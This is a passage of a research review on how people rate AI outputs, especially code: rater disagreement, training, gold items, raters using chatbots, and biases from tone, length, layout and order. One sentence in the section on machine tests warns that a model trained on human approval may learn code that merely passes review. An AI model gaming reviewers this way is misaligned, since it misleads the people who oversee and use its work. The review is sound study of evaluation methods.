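For the other programs, raters often disagreed about what counted as correct. One program completed the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, but it opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Its four grades were D, C−, B+ and A+. The two strict raters penalised the extra windows, while the other two gave more weight to the completed tasks. Another program received two Fs, an A and an A+. The researchers had accidentally added files that stopped it compiling. They told everyone to delete the files, but some raters may not have. A study should therefore give raters a program that is ready to run, or they may judge different programs.

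After the grading, 24 of the 28 raters said they had been consistent. But only two gave the copied program the same four grades both times, and one of those had spotted the copy, suspected plagiarism and changed both sets of grades to F. The regrading figures may exaggerate the usual inconsistency, because Messer and colleagues chose copies with middling grades, where raters disagreed most. One copied program per rater is also too few to identify the unreliable individuals. Even so, the results show that asking raters whether they were consistent is no substitute for testing them.

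### Preferences about style

Raters may disagree about style because they don't notice the relevant differences, or because they notice them but have different tastes. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, largely ruled out the first explanation. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in comments, modularity (how far the code is divided into small reusable parts), complexity (how its running time and memory use grow with the input) or readability. The 73 developers who rated them had first passed a test by identifying such differences without a mistake, and each pair came with a description of how the two programs differed.

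Three developers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). One pair contained two programs for generating Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with a comment on nearly every step. The ratings were 5, 1 and 1, so the gaps between each two raters were 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67. Across all pairs, the average gap was 1.93 for comments, 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for complexity and 1.49 for readability.

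If two people picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, with each number equally likely, their ratings would differ by 1.94 on average. The gap for comments is almost the same. This comparison is only a rough guide because real ratings aren't spread evenly. Random ratings would differ by 1.25 on average if everyone used only the numbers from 1 to 4, and by 2.5 if everyone used only 0 and 5. The smaller gap for readability could mean that developers agreed more about it, or just that they avoided the ends of the scale.

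Krippendorff's alpha would settle this because it accounts for how people used the scale. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately left out agreement coefficients because they saw a paradox in seeking a gold standard for subjective preferences. They are right that a majority vote on comments doesn't make the minority wrong, but alpha doesn't require a right answer. It measures how far developers share a preference, which is useful to know before training a model to satisfy all of them.

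Some of the disagreement probably came from the question, which asked developers what they would choose in their daily work. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who said that such choices depended on company and project requirements. Raters may therefore have imagined different projects. For complexity, some developers may have thought about the slowest possible case and others about the typical one. A researcher can reduce this disagreement by describing the situation, such as a program that a team of ten will maintain for five years, or one that will run once on a small file.

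### What developers choose for their own work

Developers who judge answers to their own requests know what the code is for. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied about 500 choices by such developers in each of three settings. In completion, the developer picks one of two suggestions for continuing a file. In editing, they highlight some code, say what to change and pick one of two revisions. In chat, they ask a question and choose between two full answers. The alternatives typically differed by 5 lines in completion, 9 in editing and 123 in chat.

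The researchers also asked a panel of other people to judge 30 examples from each setting. The majority picked the same option as the original user in 25 examples for completion (83 per cent), 21 for chat (70 per cent) and 20 for editing (67 per cent). With so few examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for editing runs from 49 to 81 per cent, so the panel may have done little better than guessing. The completion figure could be too high, because the researchers kept only cases in which the user had accepted the second suggestion. If the panel saw the suggestions in the same order, any bias towards the second one would have counted as agreement.

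Mittal and colleagues built a tool called TRACE to find out what drove the developers' choices. A language model first compares the two options on criteria such as clarity or error handling, and records which option does better on each. TRACE then fits a formula that predicts the developers' choices from these comparisons, with a weight for each criterion. It also fits the formula to the choices of 13 model judges, to show where developers and models weight the same criterion differently.

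In chat, developers gave more weight than the model judges to details specific to their problem, and less to explanations of the code. In editing and completion, they cared more than the judges about explicit, clear code. For example, one user preferred a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of eight judges chose a shorter version that left it implicit. Across the three settings, the weights differed significantly on eight criteria. The best judges matched the user's choice only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, but the judges were models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

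These weights are relative, so they don't show that developers dislike explanations or ignore whether code works. They also depend on a language model's labels for which option is clearer. When Mittal and colleagues ran that step twice, the results correlated at 0.91, so the model was consistent, but developers might not have agreed with it. The safer conclusion is that "better code" means different things in different settings. Researchers who want to know which edit a developer would accept should ask the developer who requested it, since equally skilled outsiders may get a third of the choices wrong.

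### Running the code

Many raters see only the text of a program and have to imagine what it does. BigCodeArena, a public voting site in the style of Chatbot Arena, runs the code for them (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A visitor asks for a program, such as a game or a web page, and can then use two models' versions side by side. The site shows neither version until both are ready, so that visitors don't favour the faster model. Visitors can also change the code and run it again.

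To check the votes, two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the comparisons without knowing the original verdicts. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4 per cent of the time (kappa 0.61) and the other 86.0 per cent (kappa 0.72). They agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time (kappa 0.67). These kappas imply that chance agreement was about 50 per cent, as it would be if people mostly chose between A and B and seldom called a tie.

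This agreement rate is higher than the roughly three in four typical of text answers, but the study can't show that running the code made the difference, because the tasks and raters also differed and no group judged the same programs by reading alone. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning some raters to read the programs and others to run them. Detecting a rise in agreement from 75 to 83 per cent would take about 400 pairs in each group.

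Zhuo and colleagues ran such a comparison with model judges. Of 15 models, 13 predicted the human votes better when they also saw the results of running the code. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 54.6 to 63.8 per cent, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3 to 46.8 per cent. The general improvement doesn't show that the votes were more accurate, because the voters had also seen the programs running, and a judge with the same information should find their votes easier to predict.

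Running a program can also give raters too much confidence in it. Zhuo and colleagues recorded how visitors used programs with a visual interface and found that 72 per cent of these sessions lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to see that a button does nothing, but not to find an error that appears only with unusual input. If a program fails on 5 per cent of inputs, a visitor who tries five at random has a 23 per cent chance of seeing a failure, while an automated test with 100 random inputs has a 99 per cent chance. Visitors tend to try ordinary inputs, so their real chance is probably lower. A program with a serious security hole may also work perfectly for everyone who tries it.

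Where both programs worked, the remaining disagreements were mainly about how they handled input, error messages and interaction. A computer can't easily decide which of two working programs is more pleasant to use, so human raters who can run the code are most useful for these comparisons.

### Reviewing pull requests

In most software projects, a developer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. These reviews resemble ratings, but an approval is weak evidence of quality because the reviewer may have only glanced at the description. Review comments may not assess the code either, so *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates non-evaluative comments from the rest when comparing reviews of AI-generated and human-written changes.

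Counting later repairs is one way to look for missed faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured how often a developer at one company followed a pull request with a bug fix in the same project within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after pull requests labelled as AI-authored than after others, against a base rate of 45.5 per cent. Taken alone, this suggests that reviewers were letting more faulty AI code through.

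But the developers were also 4.8 points more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a new feature, which has nothing to do with faults. After allowing for this higher overall activity, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points, well within chance (p = 0.78). That p-value implies a margin of about two points either way, so a small increase in missed faults remains possible. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change, and their measure would miss faults that another developer repaired or that nobody had found yet.

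Such records therefore don't show how accurate a reviewer is. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue, calibration (how well their confidence matches their accuracy) and tendency to trust automated work, especially among junior and mid-level reviewers. It also raises the question of which evidence helps reviewers, such as a log of the tests already run. Until such studies exist, a researcher who wants to use approvals as ratings should have other developers examine a random sample of approved changes and count the faults they find.

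### What to test and what to ask

A study should use a machine to measure any property that a machine can measure. Machines are cheaper than human raters and don't tire. Human approval is also a risky substitute, because a model trained on it may learn to write code that merely passes review. People still have to decide what the machine should check and rate whatever it can't measure.

| Property | Test by machine | Ask people |
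|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Run tests, including unusual inputs | Developers: do the tests cover what the user asked for? |
| Efficiency | Measure time and memory on realistic inputs | Developers on the project: is extra speed worth harder code? |
| Security | Run a static analyser | Security specialists: is there a hole the analyser can't detect? |
| Comments, modularity and readability | Count comments or functions, if the project has rules for them | Developers who will maintain the code: which version would they rather have? |
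| Fit with the request | Check any explicit requirements | The person who made the request: which version would they use? |
| Ease of use | Check that the program starts and its controls respond | Intended users who can run it: which version works better for them? |

Passing the automated checks doesn't prove that a program is good. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an analyser detects only certain kinds of vulnerability. It can also raise false alarms, so when its result conflicts with the experts' judgement, somebody should investigate before counting the experts as wrong.

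Machine checks should come first, so that raters don't spend eight minutes studying a program that fails to compile and can concentrate on differences that need judgement. Agreement between raters will probably fall, because the checks remove the easiest comparisons. Researchers should report the test results and the human preferences separately, as with the ratings of two panels.

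## Training raters and checking their work

An expert can spot a wrong dose or a security hole and still not know how many points to take off for it. Exam companies have the same problem with essays, because two good English teachers can give the same essay different marks. ETS (2010), the American organisation that runs the GRE graduate admission test, warns that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" and says raters need training in the scoring procedure for each question they will mark.

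### How testing organisations prepare raters

Training begins with a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. Raters then study anchors, which are real essays scored by experts, so they know what an essay with a given score looks like. Next they score practice essays, and a trainer tells them what scores the experts gave and why. Raters must pass a qualifying test before their scores count. According to ETS's *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring*, they take such a test every time they score.

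While raters work, experienced raters known as scoring leaders keep checking them by rescoring some essays and slipping in others with known scores. They do this partly to catch rater drift, a change in how raters interpret and use the criteria (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*). The growing share of "both are bad" votes on Arena may be an example of drift.

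The wording of the rubric also affects agreement. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* gives the example of a rubric that awarded a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version specified the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30 per cent, probably because raters can count details but have to judge thoroughness.

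Guides for rating AI outputs can resemble the older version. Cox quotes one for ChatGPT's raters that asks for a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Two conscientious raters could disagree about what counts as "appropriately" warm in every reply, unless someone shows them examples that are too warm and too cold.

### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training uses examples like these to give raters a shared idea of good and poor work. In a typical session, a trainer defines each quality and describes what would earn a low, middling or high score. The raters then score a practice example and compare their scores, and the trainer explains what the score should have been. In psychology experiments, the training often takes about 45 minutes.

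Psychologists turned to this method after an earlier one failed. In the 1970s, trainers taught raters to avoid suspicious patterns, such as too many high scores or the same score for every quality. Raczynski (2014), in a dissertation on training essay raters, recounts a 1980 experiment in which students rated instructors. Students trained to avoid the patterns produced fewer of them, but their ratings were less accurate than those of students with no training. Such patterns can be correct, since an instructor who is good at everything deserves uniformly high scores. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* pooled ten studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between the patterns and accuracy, which gives little reason to trust ratings just because they lack these patterns.

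Frame-of-reference training has a better record. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed 29 studies in *Rater training for performance appraisal* and found that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80 per cent of untrained ones. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) used over four times as many studies and found a smaller effect, about 0.50, which corresponds to 69 per cent. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which is how well a rater orders people on each quality, and this is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank outputs.

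Most of this research concerned job performance, and it usually measured accuracy against experts' scores. Training therefore taught raters to score more like the experts, including any bias the experts shared. One trial found no significant effect of training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. But a simple comparison of two groups totalling 47 people would detect a standardised effect of 0.50 only about 40 per cent of the time.

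Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train in a group or to work alone and meet occasionally with a trainer. Both sets of raters then scored 50 essays about equally accurately, so raters who work from home don't have to come to a classroom for training.

Practice seems to improve raters' accuracy more than explanation does. In an experiment described in *Rater training*, repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. Teaching raters the standards improved their agreement but did not make them more accurate than a control group. A project that only sends its raters a longer guide may therefore increase their agreement without making their ratings more accurate.

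### Training people to judge AI outputs

There is much less evidence about training for AI outputs. In an early experiment, Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. With texts from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, untrained raters were right 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Other raters first received one of three short trainings:

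| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with feedback | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human-written and one AI-generated, with feedback | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a significant difference, and their effect was just 0.25 standard deviations. Agreement among raters was a poor guide to accuracy. Story raters given written advice had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, the highest in the experiment, but were right only 50 per cent of the time. Those who had practised on single texts had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57 per cent of the time.

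The practice did change what raters looked at. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content doubled from 25 to 50 per cent, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47 to 33 per cent. Three examples are very little training by the standards of exam scoring, and recognising a machine's writing is a different skill from judging whether an answer is good. A few minutes of training did little for this one hard task, but that doesn't show that raters of AI outputs can't learn.

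Raters who have practised together can agree fairly well on AI outputs. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), such raters used a rubric to judge feedback that teaching assistants and language models had written on students' answers about code. They agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time. A model judge with the same rubric, but without the practice, agreed with them about 70 per cent of the time. No human raters used the rubric without practising, so the gap could be due to the missing practice or to other differences between models and people.

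### Better judgement or only closer agreement

In a study presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, raters scored AI-generated code either alone or with AI-generated feedback, based on a rubric, as they worked. The researchers collected over 2,400 ratings of code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift, covering qualities such as readability and modularity. The feedback raised Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient that is high when raters' scores rise and fall together, by as much as 0.19 in Python and Swift.

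The researchers concluded that the guidance had cleared up ambiguous instructions while leaving room for real differences of opinion. That may be right, but raters who follow the same assistant will also agree more when the assistant is wrong. Suppose three raters score a set of programs, and the programs' quality and each rater's own error both have a variance of 1. Cronbach's alpha is 0.75, and quality accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the raters' average. An assistant then halves the variance of each rater's own error to 0.5, but leads all three to favour heavily commented code, which adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5. Alpha rises to 0.90, while quality's share of the variance in the average falls to 60 per cent.

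When raters had guidance, their scores for readability and understandability had a correlation of 0.85, which the researchers took as a sign of coherence. The two qualities are related, but the halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and use it for both scores, would also produce a high correlation.

A researcher testing whether guidance improves judgement needs a measure that the assistant can't influence. For readability, other developers could modify each program while the researcher records how long they take and how many mistakes they make. If guided raters predict those results better than unguided raters, the guidance has helped. The researcher should also give some raters deliberately bad advice to see how many follow it.

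In *PrismaCoder* (2026), 20 people and three model judges scored 100 code samples, both with a single overall score and with a detailed rubric. Agreement between each model judge and the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92 with the rubric. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the scores, rose less, from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67. Part of the gain in alpha may therefore have come from people and models using the same part of the scale. Neither coefficient measures whether the rubric gives better code higher scores.

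### Attention checks, gold items and time limits

Projects also need to identify raters who aren't trying or can't do the task. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as one that tells them to choose "B". A gold item is an ordinary-looking output or pair that the project already has an answer for. Time limits flag work that is too fast or too slow.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
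|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Raters who don't read the question | Raters who read but judge badly, or who ask a chatbot |
| Gold item | Random answers, deliberately wrong answers and lack of skill | Mistakes that the author of the answer key also makes |
| Minimum time | Raters who click straight through | Raters who leave the page open and then guess |
| Maximum time | Raters who have left the task | Careless raters who finish quickly; it also pushes careful ones to skim |

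A handful of gold items isn't enough to judge a rater. If raters must get at least eight out of ten pairs right, someone choosing at random passes 5 per cent of the time, but a good rater who is right 80 per cent of the time fails about one attempt in three. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 14, the random rater still passes about 6 per cent of the time, but the good rater fails only 9 per cent of the time. Gold items can also expose sabotage, because a random rater will get about ten of the 20 right, while a skilled rater who deliberately picks the worse output will get about four.

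Errors in the answer key make gold items a less reliable test of raters. Suppose the longer answer is better in 12 of 20 gold pairs, but the author of the key likes long answers and marks the longer one as better in 18. Six of the key's answers are then wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer matches the key 90 per cent of the time, while a rater who judges every pair correctly matches it only 70 per cent of the time. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, the project keeps the first rater and dismisses the second. If the project also uses the key for training, new raters will learn from the feedback to prefer long answers.

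A project can reduce this risk by taking the answer key from ground truth where it exists, such as test results for code. Elsewhere, at least two people should answer each gold item independently, and the project should drop any item they disagree on. The set should include plenty of pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer is better. If otherwise good raters keep failing an item, somebody should check the key before blaming them.

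Asking raters to explain some of their choices can reveal careless work that the choices alone would not show. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6 per cent of their participants for explanations that were copied from the task, vague, inconsistent with the rating or otherwise unusable. But raters can now get a chatbot to write a plausible explanation.

### Raters who use AI

When raters ask a chatbot which output is better, they submit its answer instead of their own judgement. If ten raters consult the same model, they may agree almost perfectly while contributing only one opinion. The model may also do well on gold items, so high scores on them don't prove that a person made the judgements.

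Recent measurements of AI use come from surveys rather than rating tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8 per cent of the 50 people recruited through Prolific (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 19 per cent) and 83.7 per cent of the 49 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (71 to 91 per cent).

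The platforms clearly differed, but neither figure applies to crowd workers in general. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Raters also have less reason to use AI when choosing between two outputs, which takes one click, than when writing a paragraph, unless the outputs are long or technical.

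Common safeguards worked poorly in this survey. Suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be chance, but a minimum completion time would not have identified the suspected users. A comprehension question worked better. Of the suspected users, 67 per cent answered it correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Chatbots could answer it easily, so Xu and Malkin suggest that the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

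For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-generated. This doesn't show how many workers used AI, and some of the other 56 researchers may have received AI-generated answers without noticing. Of the 44, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but Xu and Malkin's timings offer little support for doing so. Nine of the 155 people in the final sample said they had used AI to answer parts of the survey.

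Companies rely partly on human reviewers to catch raters who use AI. An internal document for OpenAI projects, quoted by Cox, tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". It also tells them not to reveal why they suspect someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it hard for a wrongly accused rater to respond. When two researchers judged answers to Xu and Malkin's survey by style, they suspected six people whom the other evidence had not flagged and missed 11 whom it had flagged.

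### Working conditions

Contractors told Cox that people often lose this work for using AI. One dismissed contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and found no joy in the job. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, as described earlier.

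The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short for accurate work. The median wage was US$15 an hour, and 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks.

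A few contractors' accounts to a journalist can show that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often. The union's percentages cover only the people who answered its survey, who may have been unhappier than other data workers. They also don't show how many ratings were wrong as a result.

A project's time estimates could plausibly affect rating quality through pay. Suppose a careful comparison takes eight minutes, but the project allows four and pays US$1, aiming for US$15 an hour. A rater who reads both outputs properly earns US$7.50 an hour, while one who skims them in two minutes earns US$30. Careful raters then have a reason to skim or leave. A project can avoid this by timing careful raters in a pilot and paying for the time they needed, including training.

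## Keeping length, layout, tone and order from deciding the rating

A rater who skims two outputs still notices how sure each one sounds, how long and tidy it is, and whether it cites anything. These features also influence careful raters, usually in the same direction. The best way to measure a feature's effect on ratings is to change only that feature. Researchers more often look for the effect in existing ratings, where longer or more confident outputs may also be better.

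### Assertive tone

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether this makes raters miss errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For four sets of outputs, they added an instruction that raters couldn't see: sound cautious and unsure of the topic, sound authoritative and persuasive, use simple words as if for a child, or use long words and technical terms. A fifth set had no added instruction.

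Crowd workers checked the 1,500 outputs for errors, a second group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. An instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked about 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the researchers reported an error, excluding outputs in which the model refused to answer.

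| Instruction | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: crowd | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd underreported factual errors throughout, but the shortfall grew from 5 percentage points for cautious outputs to 22 for assertive ones. For every 100 cautious outputs in which the researchers found a factual error, the crowd reported about 57, compared with about 9 for assertive outputs.

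Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only 48 to 60 outputs per instruction. The shortfall grew by 17 points, with a roughly calculated margin of about 15 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The crowd's figures are more precise because they come from more outputs. Crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive outputs, but the researchers' check provided no evidence that those outputs had fewer.

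Telling the models to be cautious changed more than their tone. Their outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and they refused 24 per cent of requests, compared with 3.5 per cent normally. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim and change only phrases such as "I think" or "certainly".

Complex language had no clear effect on the factual errors the crowd reported. It may have made repetition harder to notice, since the crowd found repetition in 3.2 per cent of the complex outputs and the researchers found it in 15.2 per cent.

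Hosking and colleagues also studied which errors an overall score reflects. Crowd workers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and other crowd workers scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Harmful content and poor grammar appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, too few to show whether they affected the score.

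Raters may have missed the factual errors or cared more about other things. The error labels were also less reliable for facts (AC1 of 0.64) than for refusals (0.94), and unreliable labels make any link with the overall score look weaker than it is. Whatever the reason, a developer who relies on overall scores will learn much more about refusals than about false statements.

Asking about each error separately helps, but it doesn't prevent the halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. They correctly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

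The order of the questions also affects the overall score. Raters who had just checked an output for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Researchers who want the overall score to reflect correctness can therefore ask about errors first, but the score then no longer measures what people would prefer unprompted. To remove tone from the judgement, researchers can rewrite each answer's claims as plain sentences and have raters check those.

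Later evidence comes mostly from votes, not from altered outputs. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, had a model label which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then compared the labels with people's choices. Each trait's "strength", from −1 to 1, is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, about the same as being more factually correct (0.11). Acknowledging limits or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. Correct answers may also sound more confident, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the preference was for confidence itself. The same problem applies to the correlation of 0.68 that Hosking and colleagues found between assertiveness and overall quality.

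Users also tend to vote for cheerful answers. Arena reported in 2025 that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. But very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Those users wanted a harsh tone, so a study that removed it would have removed part of the answer's quality.

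### Length and layout

A long answer looks thorough, and headings and lists make it look organised, even to someone who hasn't followed the content. Going by the scores in Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, crowd workers would choose a correct answer of about 100 words over a correct one of about 50 words 67 per cent of the time, and the more careful "experts" would do so 68 per cent of the time. This needn't be a bias, because the longer answer had room for more information.

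The same preference appears in larger collections of ratings. People chose the longer answer in 60.2 per cent of comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes by users of the company's chat application. On that leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other answer won 67 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent.

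These raw win rates mix the appeal of length with the quality of the models that write long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena tried to separate them by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(A beats B) = (rA − rB) + g(zA − zB)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, rA and rB are the models' scores, and zA and zB measure a feature of the two answers, such as length. g measures how strongly that feature influences voters. If g is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. A program estimates g and all the scores together from the same votes.

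The estimate depends on the length difference varying between comparisons. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time when A's answer is one unit longer, and 55 per cent of the time when it is one unit shorter. The logits are 0.85 and 0.20. Their midpoint, 0.52, is the gap between the two scores, and half their difference, 0.32, is g. At equal length, A would win about 63 per cent of the time. If A's answer is longer in 80 per cent of comparisons, its raw win rate is 67 per cent, so the adjustment removes about four percentage points. If A's answers were always one unit longer, votes on this pair alone could not separate length from quality, and the estimate would depend on votes on other models.

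LMSYS measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as far apart. It measured headings, lists and bold text the same way and put all four features on a common scale. The estimated effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would win an otherwise even match 56 per cent of the time, and an answer one unit higher on lists would win less than 51 per cent of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the estimated effect of lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

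Both leaderboards changed noticeably after adjustment. This table shows some of the larger shifts in rank:

| Model | Leaderboard | Unadjusted | Length only | Layout only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale AI, 2025 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
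| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scale AI, 2025 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | Scale AI, 2025 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For Scale AI, the last column also includes loading time. Scale AI's published leaderboard ranks a model by how many rivals are clearly ahead of it, so when many models are closely matched, a few points can move a model several places.

Length and layout influence expert raters too. Findeis compared expert and non-expert ratings of the same 10,000 pairs of answers. The preference for wordier answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert ratings, and 0.37 in both samples of non-expert ratings. If one answer was wordier in every pair, experts chose it about 65 per cent of the time and non-experts about 68 per cent. Recruiting experts would therefore have reduced this preference only slightly.

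Models can also differ greatly in these features. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one Meta released to the public. According to Findeis, the experimental version gave the wordier answer in nearly every pair and used more bold and italic text. Users who chose the public model because of the experimental version's ranking got a different style of answer.

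### When length is a real merit

Style adjustment can remove credit for real quality along with bias, because the formula treats a useful explanation the same as padding of equal length. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. If that was why A's longer answers won more often in the example above, the four points that the adjustment removed reflected real quality.

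The value of length also depends on the task. In the Arena votes that Findeis analysed, wordiness had a strength of 0.20 for song lyrics, 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, and −0.03 for professional emails, where conciseness scored 0.10. A single g for all three would correct too much for some tasks and too little for others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the company found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search while it studied the difference.

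LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the estimated effects of style on its main leaderboard were fairly stable from April to July 2025. This stability makes the adjustment for style more dependable, but it doesn't show that the style preference is a bias, because a genuine need for detail would be just as stable. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem, so raters weren't simply rewarding length.

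An experiment can separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful content that longer answers may contain. A researcher could take 400 answers and make two longer versions of each, one padded with empty phrases and one with a useful example of the same length. Different raters would then compare each version with the original. If the padded version wins 60 per cent of the time, raters favour length itself. If the padded version wins 45 per cent and the one with the example wins 65 per cent, raters are rewarding content, and adjusting for length would be a mistake. With 400 comparisons of each kind, each win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

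A study can also reduce the effect of style before rating starts, by displaying every answer as plain text if layout is irrelevant to its question, or by asking the models for answers of similar length. Neither method suits a study of what users would choose in practice, since users see the full, formatted answer. Such a study should publish the unadjusted ranking. A study of correctness or reasoning should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, so that readers can see how far the result depends on style.

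### Order and loading time

Position on the screen can also raise an answer's rating. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. With about 9,000 tasks, this difference of 5.1 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Most of it came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5 per cent of tasks and the first in 14.8 per cent.

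Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whichever response they read last. Raters also gave the second response a higher helpfulness score more often than the first (39.3 per cent against 33.9), but either explanation could account for this.

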